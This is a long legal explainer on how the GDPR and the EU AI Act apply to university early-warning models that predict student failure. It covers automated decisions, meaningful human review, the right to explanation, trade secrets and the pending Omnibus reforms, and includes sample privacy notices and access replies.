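The literal holding in SCHUFA does not cover most vendors of early-warning models, because they are processors and the GDPR does not count a processor as a third party. The university is the controller for both the score and whatever follows from it. The holding also does not cover a central analytics office that sends flags to tutors, since the office and the tutors belong to the same controller.

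Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether SCHUFA applies when one university both computes a risk score and acts on it. On a narrow reading, the judgment closes a gap that arises only when two organisations share the work. Where one university does everything, the student knows whom to ask, and the ordinary test of whether a person took the decision is sufficient. On a broader reading, the Court's interpretation of "decision" does not depend on credit, contracts or the number of organisations. The Court referred to contracts because the Wiesbaden court's question did. It would also be odd if a university could avoid Article 22 by having one office compute the score and another apply it, when a bank and a credit agency cannot avoid it by dividing the work in the same way.

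The broader reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Court was so concerned about circumvention. The difference matters less in practice, because if tutors apply the central office's flags mechanically, the university is taking automated decisions on either reading and is responsible for them as the controller.

SCHUFA did not lower the threshold for effects, however. Even if a tutor draws strongly on a risk score to decide whom to telephone, the score is not an automated decision if nothing more serious than the call follows.

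### What makes human involvement meaningful

A controller cannot escape Article 22 by putting a person at the end of an automated process. According to the authorities' guidelines, someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles, without any actual influence on the result, leaves the decision solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The guidelines require three things of the person who carries it out:

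- the authority to change the decision
- the competence to do so
- consideration of all the relevant data

For the example model, authority means that a tutor can dismiss a flag without asking permission or justifying every departure from the score. Competence means knowing how often a score of 0.62 is a false alarm and which students the inputs measure badly. The relevant data include more than the three inputs. Even a competent tutor who sees only a red mark beside a name cannot discover the unrecorded extension.

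Under the guidelines, controllers should also record in the DPIA how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The stage matters because a review after the decision does not count as human involvement in making it. If software removes students from a course on Monday and a committee hears appeals on Friday, the removals are still automated decisions. The appeal is a safeguard, which the university can rely on only if an exception to the ban on automated decisions applies.

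Courts examine what human reviewers actually do. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic. A university in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewers do, and a policy stating that "staff make the final decision" would not be enough.

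The guidelines are almost six years older than SCHUFA, and the two do not fit together perfectly. Under the guidelines, a decision falls outside Article 22 if a competent person considers all the data, even if that person gives the score great weight. Under SCHUFA, that weight may turn the score itself into a decision. One way to reconcile them is to say that a person "draws strongly" on a score only if the rest of the file makes practically no difference. Another is to accept that a score can be decisive even when the reviewer is conscientious. To be safe on both views, a university has to ensure that the other evidence regularly changes outcomes.

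### Four uses of the example model

The arithmetic of the example model is the same in each of the following cases. Only what happens after the score differs.

| Use | Solely automated? | Significant effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor reads a dashboard and decides whom to call | No | Normally not | No |
| Software emails a reminder to every student above 0.6 | Yes | Normally not | Normally not |
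| Software removes every student above 0.6 from the course | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An adviser moves flagged students to a slower programme and follows the flag almost every time | Disputed | Yes | Probably, unless the university can show that the review is real |

The dashboard is the easy case as long as the tutor uses it to offer help, but the position is less clear for students whom the tutor never notices. A student with the same record as the flagged one, but with five active days instead of four, has a score of 0.59 and gets no call. Missing a telephone call hardly matters. But if the flag controlled entry to scarce and valuable support, such as paid tutoring for 30 students, the software would in effect refuse everyone below the cut-off without any person having looked at them. It is an open question whether missing out on extra support is a "similarly significant" effect. The more the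 support improves a student's chances of passing, the stronger the argument that it is.

The reminder email is fully automated, like the messages that the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya sends. It probably involves a decision too, because the Court reads that word broadly. It falls outside Article 22 because a student can ignore an email, but the wording matters. "Two assignments are missing, and here is how to get help" is harmless. "Our system predicts that you will fail" could push an anxious student into withdrawing, and the guidelines treat effects on a person's choices as relevant. For targeted advertising, they also treat exploiting knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities as a factor. A message that threatens the loss of funding would come closer still to falling under Article 22.

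Automatic removal from the course meets all three conditions. It affects the student's access to education and probably changes their legal position. The university would need an exception and, as shown above, would struggle to find one. Consent is doubtful, automation is not plausibly necessary when staff could check the flags, and a general teaching law does not authorise the decision. The simplest solution is for a person to review the whole file and decide before anything happens to the student.

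Whether a risk score counts as an automated decision is contested when an adviser reviews it before acting. Suppose an adviser reviews 100 flagged students, each with a predicted 0.62 risk of failing, and moves 97 of them to a programme that takes a year longer. If the model is well calibrated, about 38 of the 100 would have passed the normal course. Even if the three students the adviser left on the normal course were all among those 38, about 35 students would lose a year unnecessarily.

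A high rate of agreement does not prove that the adviser simply approves whatever the model flags. No adviser could identify all 38, and if a model were right 97 times out of 100, a careful reviewer would agree with it about that often. But with a score of 0.62, other evidence could often change the decision, and the adviser found that it did so in only three cases. The university would at least have to explain why. It could point to the time spent on each file, the information available besides the score, written reasons that mention facts outside the model, and cases in which an adviser overruled the flag without getting into trouble. An adviser who had two minutes per student and saw only the score would not meet the guidelines' test, even with an override rate of 10%.

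SCHUFA weakens the university's position because the Court gave weight to how often lenders followed the score, and a rate of 97% is hard to distinguish from "almost all cases". How far reviewers resist software in practice is an empirical question. The AI Act's own rules on human oversight do not replace the GDPR test.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The Commission's GDPR Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22. The Council has since changed its position on the article at least once.

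| Text | Basic rule | Contract exception |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 in force | Right not to be subject to an automated decision | The decision must be necessary for the contract |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Automated decisions permitted only under the listed conditions | A decision can be necessary even if a person could take it |
| Council draft, February 2026 | Law in force kept | Law in force kept |
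| Council draft, May 2026 | Right not to be subject to an automated decision | The decision must be necessary; the recital says that a human alternative does not rule this out |

The Commission's wording, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), allowed the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by software alone. The accompanying recital 38 added that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. Controllers would then compare automated methods with each other, and no longer with a decision made by a person.

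EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It expected automated decisions to become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Both versions have the same three exceptions, so the rewording alone would not make many more decisions lawful. It could still influence how courts decide unclear cases, and SCHUFA shows how much may depend on a court's interpretation. The looser necessity test would have a more direct effect.

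EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the Council's compromise text of 20 February 2026, which dropped both the amendment and recital 38. On 21 May, a further draft (Council of the EU, 2026) reintroduced the amendment, with a rewritten Article 22 that restored the words "right not to be subject". It kept the three exceptions and the minimum safeguards, including human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

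Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets this outcome. He writes for the International Center for Law & Economics, which had supported much of the Commission's reform. He considers the clarification about necessity the most useful part of the Article 22 proposal, and notes that it now remains only in recital 38, which is not binding. He also reads the restored wording as preserving the prohibition in principle from SCHUFA. The May draft would also task the European Data Protection Board with specifying criteria for decisions under Article 22, so new guidelines could eventually address the mismatch between WP251 and SCHUFA.

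The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, records no further changes to Article 22 or recital 38 in the fourth compromise text. The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), they had failed to adopt a compromise two weeks earlier, and the Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments but has no position yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, and expects the Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations between the two institutions can start only after that, and the wording of Article 22 could change again. The present article applies until they finish.

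The choice between these versions matters mainly where a contract governs the relationship with the student, as at many private universities and commercial course providers. If the Commission's wording became law, such a provider could argue that automatic removal from a course was necessary for the contract even though staff could have reviewed the files. It would still have to show that the removal itself was necessary and give the student a human review on request. A public university that acts under a statute would gain little from a wider contract exception. None of the drafts changes the requirement that the decision be solely automated and have a significant effect, so the adviser who nearly always follows the flag would remain a problem.

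### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now generally take significant decisions by software alone, on almost any legal basis, provided it informs people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use special categories of data.

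The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires the organisation to consider how far profiling produced the outcome. This test is close to the EU authorities' test, but if a university automatically removed flagged students from a course, using only the example model's three inputs, UK law would require it to offer them the safeguards, while EU law would first require it to find an exception that permits the removal.

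Which rules apply can depend on where the student is, as well as where the university is. The GDPR covers organisations outside the EU that offer services to people in it, so a British university that markets distance courses to students living in Ireland may have to apply Article 22 to them and the more permissive UK rules to their classmates in the UK.

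## What must an institution tell a student about how a score was reached?

A university must tell students in advance that it scores them, why, and with what possible consequences. A student who asks must also receive a copy of their own data, including the score. If the score amounts to an automated decision, the student has a right to an explanation of how the university reached that particular result, as the Court of Justice confirmed in February 2025. At most institutions that use early-warning models, a tutor makes the decision, and it is less clear whether the university owes the same explanation in that case.

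### Advance notice and access on request

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller to inform people without being asked. Article 15, the right of access, entitles each person to an individual answer on request.

| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data? | Data collected from the student | Data from any other source | All the personal data that the university holds about the student |
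| When? | At the time of collection | Within a month, or at the first contact if the university uses the data to contact the student | Within a month of the request, or up to three months for complex requests |
| In what form? | A general notice | A general notice | An individual reply with a copy of the data |

The example model uses both kinds of data. The data protection authorities' guidelines treat observing a person as collecting data from them, so platform activity comes under Article 13. The school grade comes under Article 13 if the student supplied it and Article 14 if an examination board did. The risk score also comes under Article 14, which covers data that a controller generates itself, as the Court of Justice noted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A tutor who telephones a flagged student is using the score to contact them, so the university must have given notice by the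 time of the call.

The university must also inform students before it uses data it already holds for a new purpose. If the privacy notice at enrolment mentioned only teaching and administration, the university must inform students again before it uses their records in a model.

Much of the required content is administrative: who the controller is, how to reach the data protection officer, the purposes, the recipients, the retention period, the student's rights and where to complain. Notices must also state the legal basis, which Article 15 does not list. All three articles require the controller to disclose any automated decision-making covered by Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the "significance" and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for the person.

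For the example model, the logic is which three inputs the software combines and whether each raises or lowers the score. The significance is that the score determines which students a tutor sees, namely everyone above 0.6. The envisaged consequence is a telephone call, or removal from the course if the university has set up the system that way. The authorities' guidelines recommend giving "real, tangible examples" of such effects.

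### The dispute over a right to explanation

For almost a decade, scholars disagreed about whether these provisions entitle a person to an explanation of a particular decision, because Article 22(3) does not list explanation among the safeguards for automated decisions. It appears only in recital 71, which is not binding.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the GDPR would in effect create such a right, because it requires meaningful information about the logic involved. In their view, any adequate explanation must show at least how the inputs relate to the prediction, which is easy for a simple model and hard for a neural network.

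Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that people have only a limited "right to be informed". They noted that the European Parliament had wanted to put a right to explanation in the article itself, but the legislature left it in the recital, which suggests a deliberate choice. They also argued that notices under Articles 13 and 14 come before any decision, so they can only describe how a system works in general. Article 15 repeats the same words, and "envisaged" consequences lie in the future, so in their view it should not require anything more. They recommended that the legislature add a real right to explanation.

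In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that the dispute over the recital missed the point, because the binding articles already require meaningful information. They considered information meaningful if it helps a person without technical training use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a full account of the system also explains each decision. This is true of the example model, since anyone who knows its four numbers can work out the 0.62. It is less convincing for a model with hundreds of decision trees, because no notice that students would read could describe it fully.

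Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued for a broader "right to legibility" in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22 and recital 71, and concluded that people must be able to understand both the data and how the algorithm uses it. A person can request access after a decision, when the controller knows which data it used and what result it reached. This is the best answer to Wachter and colleagues, whose argument about timing holds for advance notices but not for access requests.

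### The answer in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the assessment's logic. The company appealed, claiming trade secret protection.

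An Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". CK then tried to have the ruling enforced, but the City of Vienna considered that the company had already met its duty, although it had supplied nothing further. The dispute reached the Vienna Administrative Court, which noted that the information CK had received indicated a very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found CK not creditworthy.

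An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

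The Court of Justice first compared the language versions of Article 15. Some emphasise that the information should be useful and others that it should be relevant or important, while the English and German words can also mean intelligible. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. Turning to the purpose of the right, it reasoned that a person who does not understand the reasons for an automated decision cannot effectively contest it, so Article 15 must provide "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The Court cited recital 71 in support, but based the right on the binding text of Article 15.

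This is close to the reasoning of Selbst and Powles, but Wachter and colleagues were right about one important limit, because the ruling covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22(1).

The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. It must show which of the person's data the controller used and be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex system does not excuse the controller from this duty, so a university that uses gradient boosting owes as much explanation as one that uses the three-variable model. If the university cannot explain the model's results, it should not let the model make the decision.

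The Court rejected both extremes of disclosure. Merely communicating a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose the university removed the flagged student from the course automatically and then sent this as its explanation:

z = −1.0 − 0.15D + 0.8M − 0.5G, with D = 4, M = 2 and G = −1

The formula is accurate, and a statistics student could work out everything from it. But most students would not see that the two missed assignments raised the score most, so they might never mention that one assignment had an extension. The university can still attach the formula for anyone who wants it, but the Court did not require this. It cited the authorities' guidelines, under which a controller need not always disclose the full algorithm.

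As an alternative, the Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. With one missed assignment instead of two, the student's score would have been 0.43, below the cut-off of 0.6. The Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient, so it is neither compulsory nor always enough.

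What the student learns depends on which input the university varies. The university could also truthfully say that a fifth active day would have lowered the score to 0.59 and cleared the flag, but a student told only this would learn that logging in once more matters, and nothing about the assignments. A useful reply shows how the score changes with each input that the student could dispute. How to calculate reasons for larger models, and how far to trust them, is a separate problem.

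The Court added that the ordinary right of access covers checking the data. But the explanation must match what the controller actually did. If Dun & Bradstreet's information differed from the assessment behind the refusal, the company had to explain the difference. The same would apply to a university that told students its model weighed all inputs equally when it did not.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret released it from giving any further information, and an Austrian law generally excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot decide in advance the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy.

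A controller that claims secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The person may receive only part of the information, but the controller cannot simply refuse everything. The same procedure applies where an explanation would reveal other people's data, as with the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted.

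The university, as controller, must answer the student even though the vendor usually owns the trade secrets in the model. It cannot meet this duty by telling the student to ask the vendor. Its contract should therefore entitle it to a list of the inputs, the main reasons for each score and the result of changing an input, and allow it to show the model to an authority or court.

Good explanations of a small model's scores leave its vendor little to keep secret. Suppose a student learns that the score was 0.62, and that it would have been 0.43 with one missed assignment, 0.40 with ten active days and 0.50 with an average school grade. Converting these probabilities back into values of z gives four equations for the model's four numbers. Even with scores rounded to two decimals, the student would get weights of about 0.77 for missed assignments, 0.15 for active days and 0.49 for the grade,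 close to the true weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.5. A few variations reveal far less about a model with hundreds of decision trees, so its vendor has less reason to object to disclosing them.

Explaining G may mean disclosing the cohort average, which can also expose other students' data. The average normally reveals nothing about any one classmate, but in a cohort of two, a student who knows it and their own grade can work out the other student's grade.

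### When a tutor makes the decision

If a tutor reads the score and decides whom to call, Article 22 normally does not apply, and the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not directly help the student. Whether the university still has to explain the logic depends on the meaning of "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h).

On a narrow reading, the phrase sets the limit of the duty, and controllers may choose to explain more. Otherwise the duty would cover all profiling, and the reference to Article 22 would serve little purpose. The Court's reasoning also fits this reading, since it rests mainly on the right to contest an automated decision, which exists only in Article 22 cases.

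On a broader reading, "at least" must do more than let controllers volunteer information, because they never needed permission for that. Articles 13(2) and 14(2) introduce their lists as the information necessary for fair and transparent processing. If fairness sets the scope of the duty, an institution might have to explain a score that strongly influences a serious decision, even when a person makes that decision. The argument is weaker for access requests, because Article 15 has no such introduction.

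The narrow reading is probably the safer guide to what a student could enforce today, but even under that reading institutions owe students some transparency. Article 5's principles of fairness and transparency apply to all processing. Recital 60 adds that people should know about profiling and its consequences, and does not limit this to profiling that leads to an automated decision. So a university that discloses its early-warning model only with the phrase "we use data to improve teaching" has a compliance problem even if tutors make every decision themselves.

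The student can also demand the score because it is personal data. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked the examining body for a copy of the script. The Court of Justice held that both the candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because opinions and assessments count if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. A predicted probability of failing is such an assessment. In *CRIF* (C-487/21, 2023), the Court also treated the results of processing, such as a creditworthiness assessment, as personal data.

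In *CRIF*, where a credit agency had answered an access request with a summary, the Court also held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. This may include extracts from documents, or whole documents, where the person needs them to use their rights. The flagged student can therefore ask for the weekly scores, the flag, the values of the three inputs and any note the tutor made.

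In *Nowak* the Court did not treat the exam questions as the candidate's personal data, and the model's weights are similar because they apply to everybody and relate to no one in particular. But some systems, including the Open University's, show tutors a justification for each prediction. If a university stores a line such as "high risk, mainly because of two missed assignments", that line is information about the student and belongs in the copy. A student may then obtain an explanation through the ordinary right to a copy, without having to win the argument about the phrase "at least in those cases".

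The university can explain a score only from data it still holds. If it deletes the daily activity records after 14 days and keeps just the score, it can no longer tell the student why the score was 0.62 in week seven. It should save the three input values and the model version with each score, which adds little data and lets it answer accurately.

If advisers follow a score almost every time, an institution would be unwise to answer a student as though Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply, because the SCHUFA judgment may bring that score within the article. Article 86 of the AI Act separately gives a right to explanation for some decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system.

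### A sample notice

The following notice is for the example model, where tutors call flagged students and the score has no other use. Students would see only the left column.

| Text of the notice | Legal element |
|---|---|
| Your university uses a computer model to estimate which first-year students on this course may fail, so that tutors can offer them help. | Existence of profiling; purpose |
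| We do this as part of our legal task of teaching and supporting students. | Legal basis |
| From week six, the model uses three things: how many of the last 14 days you were active on the course platform, how many assignments you missed, and how your school grade compares with the average on this course. We take them from the platform and your application. | Categories and sources of data; logic |
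| Missed assignments raise the estimate. Active days and a higher grade lower it. | Logic |
| For example, a student with four active days, two missed assignments and a grade one point below average gets an estimate of 62%. | Logic, with a tangible example |
| If your estimate is above 60%, your tutor sees your name and may call you. We do not use the estimate for grades, places or funding. | Significance; envisaged consequences |
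| The estimate can be wrong. Of every 100 students with an estimate of 62%, about 38 pass. | Fairness |
| Your tutor and the company that runs the software for us receive these data. We delete the estimates when the course is over and any complaints are settled. | Recipients; retention |
| You can ask for a copy of your data, have mistakes corrected, ask us to delete data or limit their use, and complain to the data protection authority. | Rights |
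| You can object to being scored. Write to us and tell us why. | Right to object |
| Our data protection officer will answer your questions at the address below. | Contact details |

Article 21(4) requires the university to present the right to object clearly and separately from other information, so the sentence about it belongs in its own box. A real notice would also name the university and the vendor, mention any transfer of data outside the European Economic Area and explain whether students have to supply the data. Article 12 requires particularly plain language for children, so a school would have to write a shorter version that its pupils can understand without help.

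### A sample reply to the flagged student

If the student then asks what data the university holds about them and why their tutor called, the university has a month to answer and may not charge for the first copy of the data.

| Text of the reply | Legal element |
|---|---|
| In week seven, the model estimated a 62% probability that you would fail this course. This was above our limit of 60%, so your tutor saw your name. | Copy of the data: score and flag |
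| The model used these data about you: 4 active days in the last 14, 2 missed assignments, and a school grade one point below the course average. | Copy of the data; which data the model used |
| Your missed assignments raised the estimate most. | Logic: main reason for the result |
| With one missed assignment, the estimate would have been 43%. With ten active days it would have been 40%, and with an average school grade 50%. In each case your tutor would not have seen your name. | Logic: variations that change the result |
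| Your tutor decided to call you and offer help. The estimate has had no other effect. | Significance and consequences |
| We attach your other weekly estimates, your tutor's note of the call and the platform records that we still hold. | Copy of the remaining data |
| If you had an extension, or if anything else here is wrong, tell us. We will correct it and calculate the estimate again. | Right to rectification |
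| You can also object to being scored, ask us to delete data or limit their use, and complain to the data protection authority. | Other rights |
| We use these data to offer help to students who may fail. They come from the course platform and your application, and your tutor and the software company have received them. We delete the estimates when the course is over and any complaints are settled. | Purpose; categories and sources; recipients; retention |

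Because a tutor decided to call the student, the university is not clearly required to include the sentences about the main reason and the variations, unless it has already stored those reasons in the student's record. Those sentences would be essential if the software had removed the student from the course. They take little effort to include in either case, and they are the most likely to prompt the student to mention an extension.

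A reply like this one would fail:

> Your current risk status is red. Our system determines it from engagement and academic indicators, using a proprietary method. We cannot provide further details for reasons of confidentiality. Please see our privacy policy.

The reply breaks Article 15 even if Article 22 does not apply, because it contains neither the score nor the data. "Engagement and academic indicators" could mean anything from quiz results to the time of day when the student logs in, so the student cannot check for errors. The university also relies on secrecy without offering the information to the authority or a court. If the status had led to an automatic removal, the reply would also fail because it gives no explanation.

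### Proposed changes to Articles 12 to 15

The GDPR Omnibus proposal would not amend Articles 14 and 15, but its changes to Articles 12 and 13 would affect access and notice.

Under Article 12(5), a controller can already refuse a manifestly unfounded or excessive request or charge a fee for it. The Commission wanted to extend this to requests from people who use the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also proposed lowering the burden of proof for showing that a request is excessive and adding a recital that would treat overly broad requests as excessive.

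The first of these changes could matter a great deal to students. A student who requests their scores to appeal against a grade or a lost place arguably has a purpose other than data protection. Under present law, that purpose does not bar the request. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a dentist's patient was entitled to a free first copy of their records without giving a reason, even though the patient wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist.

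In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed clearer rules on abusive requests, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard they wanted the test to depend on abusive intention. The Council of the EU's draft of 20 February 2026 took that approach and required the controller to demonstrate the intention. Its examples include provoking a refusal to claim compensation and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, neither of which describes a student preparing an appeal. The Court of Justice has also ruled on abusive requests under the existing law in *Brillen Rottler*, which the law firm Oppenhoff's *Focus IT&C* (2026) lists among the quarter's main developments.

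The change to Article 13 would excuse some controllers from giving notice where people can be expected to already know who is using their data and why. The February draft confined this exemption to direct and limited relationships that involve little data and no high risk, such as a craftsman's with a client. An early-warning model would not qualify, because it regularly profiles a whole cohort and probably poses a high risk. The draft also kept an exemption for researchers who reuse data they already hold, if informing each person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but they would have to publish the information instead. A university could use this exemption to study why past students dropped out, but not to score current ones.

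The February text was an early one. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records five compromise texts between January and June, with amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR. The member states agreed on their position only in October. In March, the EU's heads of state and government had called for agreement on all pending omnibus laws by the end of 2026. The GDPR changes will miss that date because the Parliament's position is not expected until February 2027.

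## Which student analytics systems does the AI Act treat as high-risk or forbid?

The AI Act forbids software that infers students' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data. It treats systems as high-risk if they help decide admission, placement or grades, or are used to detect cheating during exams. An early-warning model that only helps tutors choose which students to call is probably neither forbidden nor high-risk, although the Act's wording leaves some doubt. The model becomes high-risk if its provider intends it for grading students or sorting them into courses.

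A provider can classify a system by answering four questions in order:

1. Does the software meet the Act's definition of an AI system?
2. Does the Act ban it?
3. Does Annex III list its intended purpose as high-risk?
4. If so, does an exemption in Article 6(3) apply?

A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, but this route is barely relevant to student analytics.

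### Is an early-warning model an AI system?

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions". The system need not adapt after deployment, so a model whose weights stay fixed all year can qualify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software is not an AI system merely because it automates a decision.

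The word "infers" causes most of the difficulty. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The AI Act therefore does not apply to the example model, because a person made up its four numbers. If a developer had trained the model on past students and arrived at the same four numbers, the exclusion would not cover it, because the software would have learned from data how to make its predictions. In both cases, the flagged student's score would be 0.62 and the GDPR would apply.

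The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system include supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples with known outcomes, among the techniques that make software an AI system. Training an early-warning model on past cohorts is a standard case of supervised learning. However, even a trained model may not qualify as an AI system if it is simple enough.

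But the same guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. Software that uses last year's failure rate as every new student's predicted risk of failing would be an example. The guidelines also exclude certain systems for mathematical optimisation, naming linear and logistic regression as examples of well-established methods. The Commission reasons that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

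A vendor could read this passage as excluding every logistic regression model, including many early-warning models. On a narrower reading, it excludes only software that speeds up or approximates established calculations, which would not cover a model that predicts whether a particular student will fail. The narrower reading fits the Act better. Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk, and lenders have used logistic regression for decades, so excluding the method would exempt much of the credit scoring that the legislature expressly listed. The risk to a student also depends on how the university uses the score, and hardly at all on the algorithm.

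Logistic regression is a sensible choice for a university that wants scores it can explain, but the university should not rely on it to avoid the AI Act. The relevant passage in the guidelines is unclear, and the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. This uncertainty does not arise with random forests or gradient boosting.

### Which systems does the Act ban?

A model that a university has trained on its own past students is an AI system under the AI Act. The Act's most relevant ban for student analytics, Article 5(1)(f), is already in force. It prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system to infer a person's emotions in a workplace or educational institution, except for medical or safety reasons.

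The article does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the Commission reads the ban in the light of that definition. Its guidelines on prohibited practices, also from February 2025, therefore distinguish between the ways in which software might detect a student's mood:

| What the software does | Banned in education? |
|---|---|
| Infers students' interest or attention from their faces in class | Yes |
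| Infers emotions from the way a student types | Yes, because typing patterns are biometric data |
| Infers the tone of an essay from its words | No, because the text is not biometric data |
| Tracks where a student looks during an online exam, to detect forbidden notes | No, because it does not infer an emotion |
| Recognises emotions in role-play for training actors or teachers | No, if the results cannot affect assessment or certification |

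The example model is clearly outside the ban because it counts active days and does not infer emotions, even if a tutor may guess that an absent student is unhappy. A vendor might, however, offer to add an "engagement" score from webcam images to improve predictions. If that score measured interest or boredom, the university could not lawfully use it, even for a helpful purpose. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the notion of emotion, but a vendor could not avoid the ban by relabelling boredom as tiredness.

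The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The Commission does not accept general monitoring of stress or wellbeing as a medical reason, so a university could not justify an emotion detector by pointing to students' mental health. If an exception applies, the system may still be high-risk because Annex III lists emotion recognition separately under biometrics.

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) could also apply to universities. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The ban does not cover offering help to a student who has stopped logging in, but it might cover using the same login record to decide who gets a room in a hall of residence.

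### The four listed uses in education

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas, including education, but only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. Point 3 of the current text, consolidated in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, covers four uses in education. The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 are the main guide to these uses and contain dozens of examples.

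| Point | Use in the Act | Inside, according to the draft | Outside, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Determining access or admission, or assigning people to institutions | Software that evaluates applications; allocation of pupils to schools | A chatbot that answers questions about admission |
| 3(b) | Evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer the learning process | Grading tests that count towards a final mark | A tool that gives learners feedback on pronunciation |
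| 3(c) | Assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access | Placing new students in beginner or advanced classes | Analysis of national trends in educational attainment |
| 3(d) | Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Online exam surveillance | Plagiarism checks on homework |

The draft could still change. The European Commission's online summary, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gave 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft expected the final version by the end of the year. The Commission did not appear to have adopted it by early December.

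The European Commission interprets "educational and vocational training institutions" to include public and private bodies at every level, from early childhood to adult education, whether they teach online or in classrooms. A commercial provider of certified evening courses is therefore in the same position as a university. Member states decide how to run their education systems, but a ministry cannot use that power to declare a listed system low-risk.

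#### Intended purpose

The European Commission determines a system's intended purpose by reading the provider's contracts, sales material and technical documents together. If these present a product as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider cannot rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service if its brochure promotes the excluded use.

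If a vendor's contract says that its risk scores are "for student support only" but its website advertises "smarter progression decisions", the product is probably high-risk, even for a university that only uses it to call students. A university that builds its own model is the provider and has to document the model's purpose itself. A university that buys a support tool and then uses it for placement may take on the provider's duties.

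Splitting the software into modules does not exempt it either. If one module computes the score and another converts it into a course level, the Commission assesses the two together, even if one of them alone would be exempt.

#### Human involvement

The European Commission considers that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a listed use under the AI Act, since it does not alter the system's purpose. This differs from the GDPR, where a great deal depends on whether an adviser really reviews a score before acting on it. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense if promising oversight were enough to avoid the category. Staff involvement matters to classification only as evidence that the software's own task is minor enough for an exemption.

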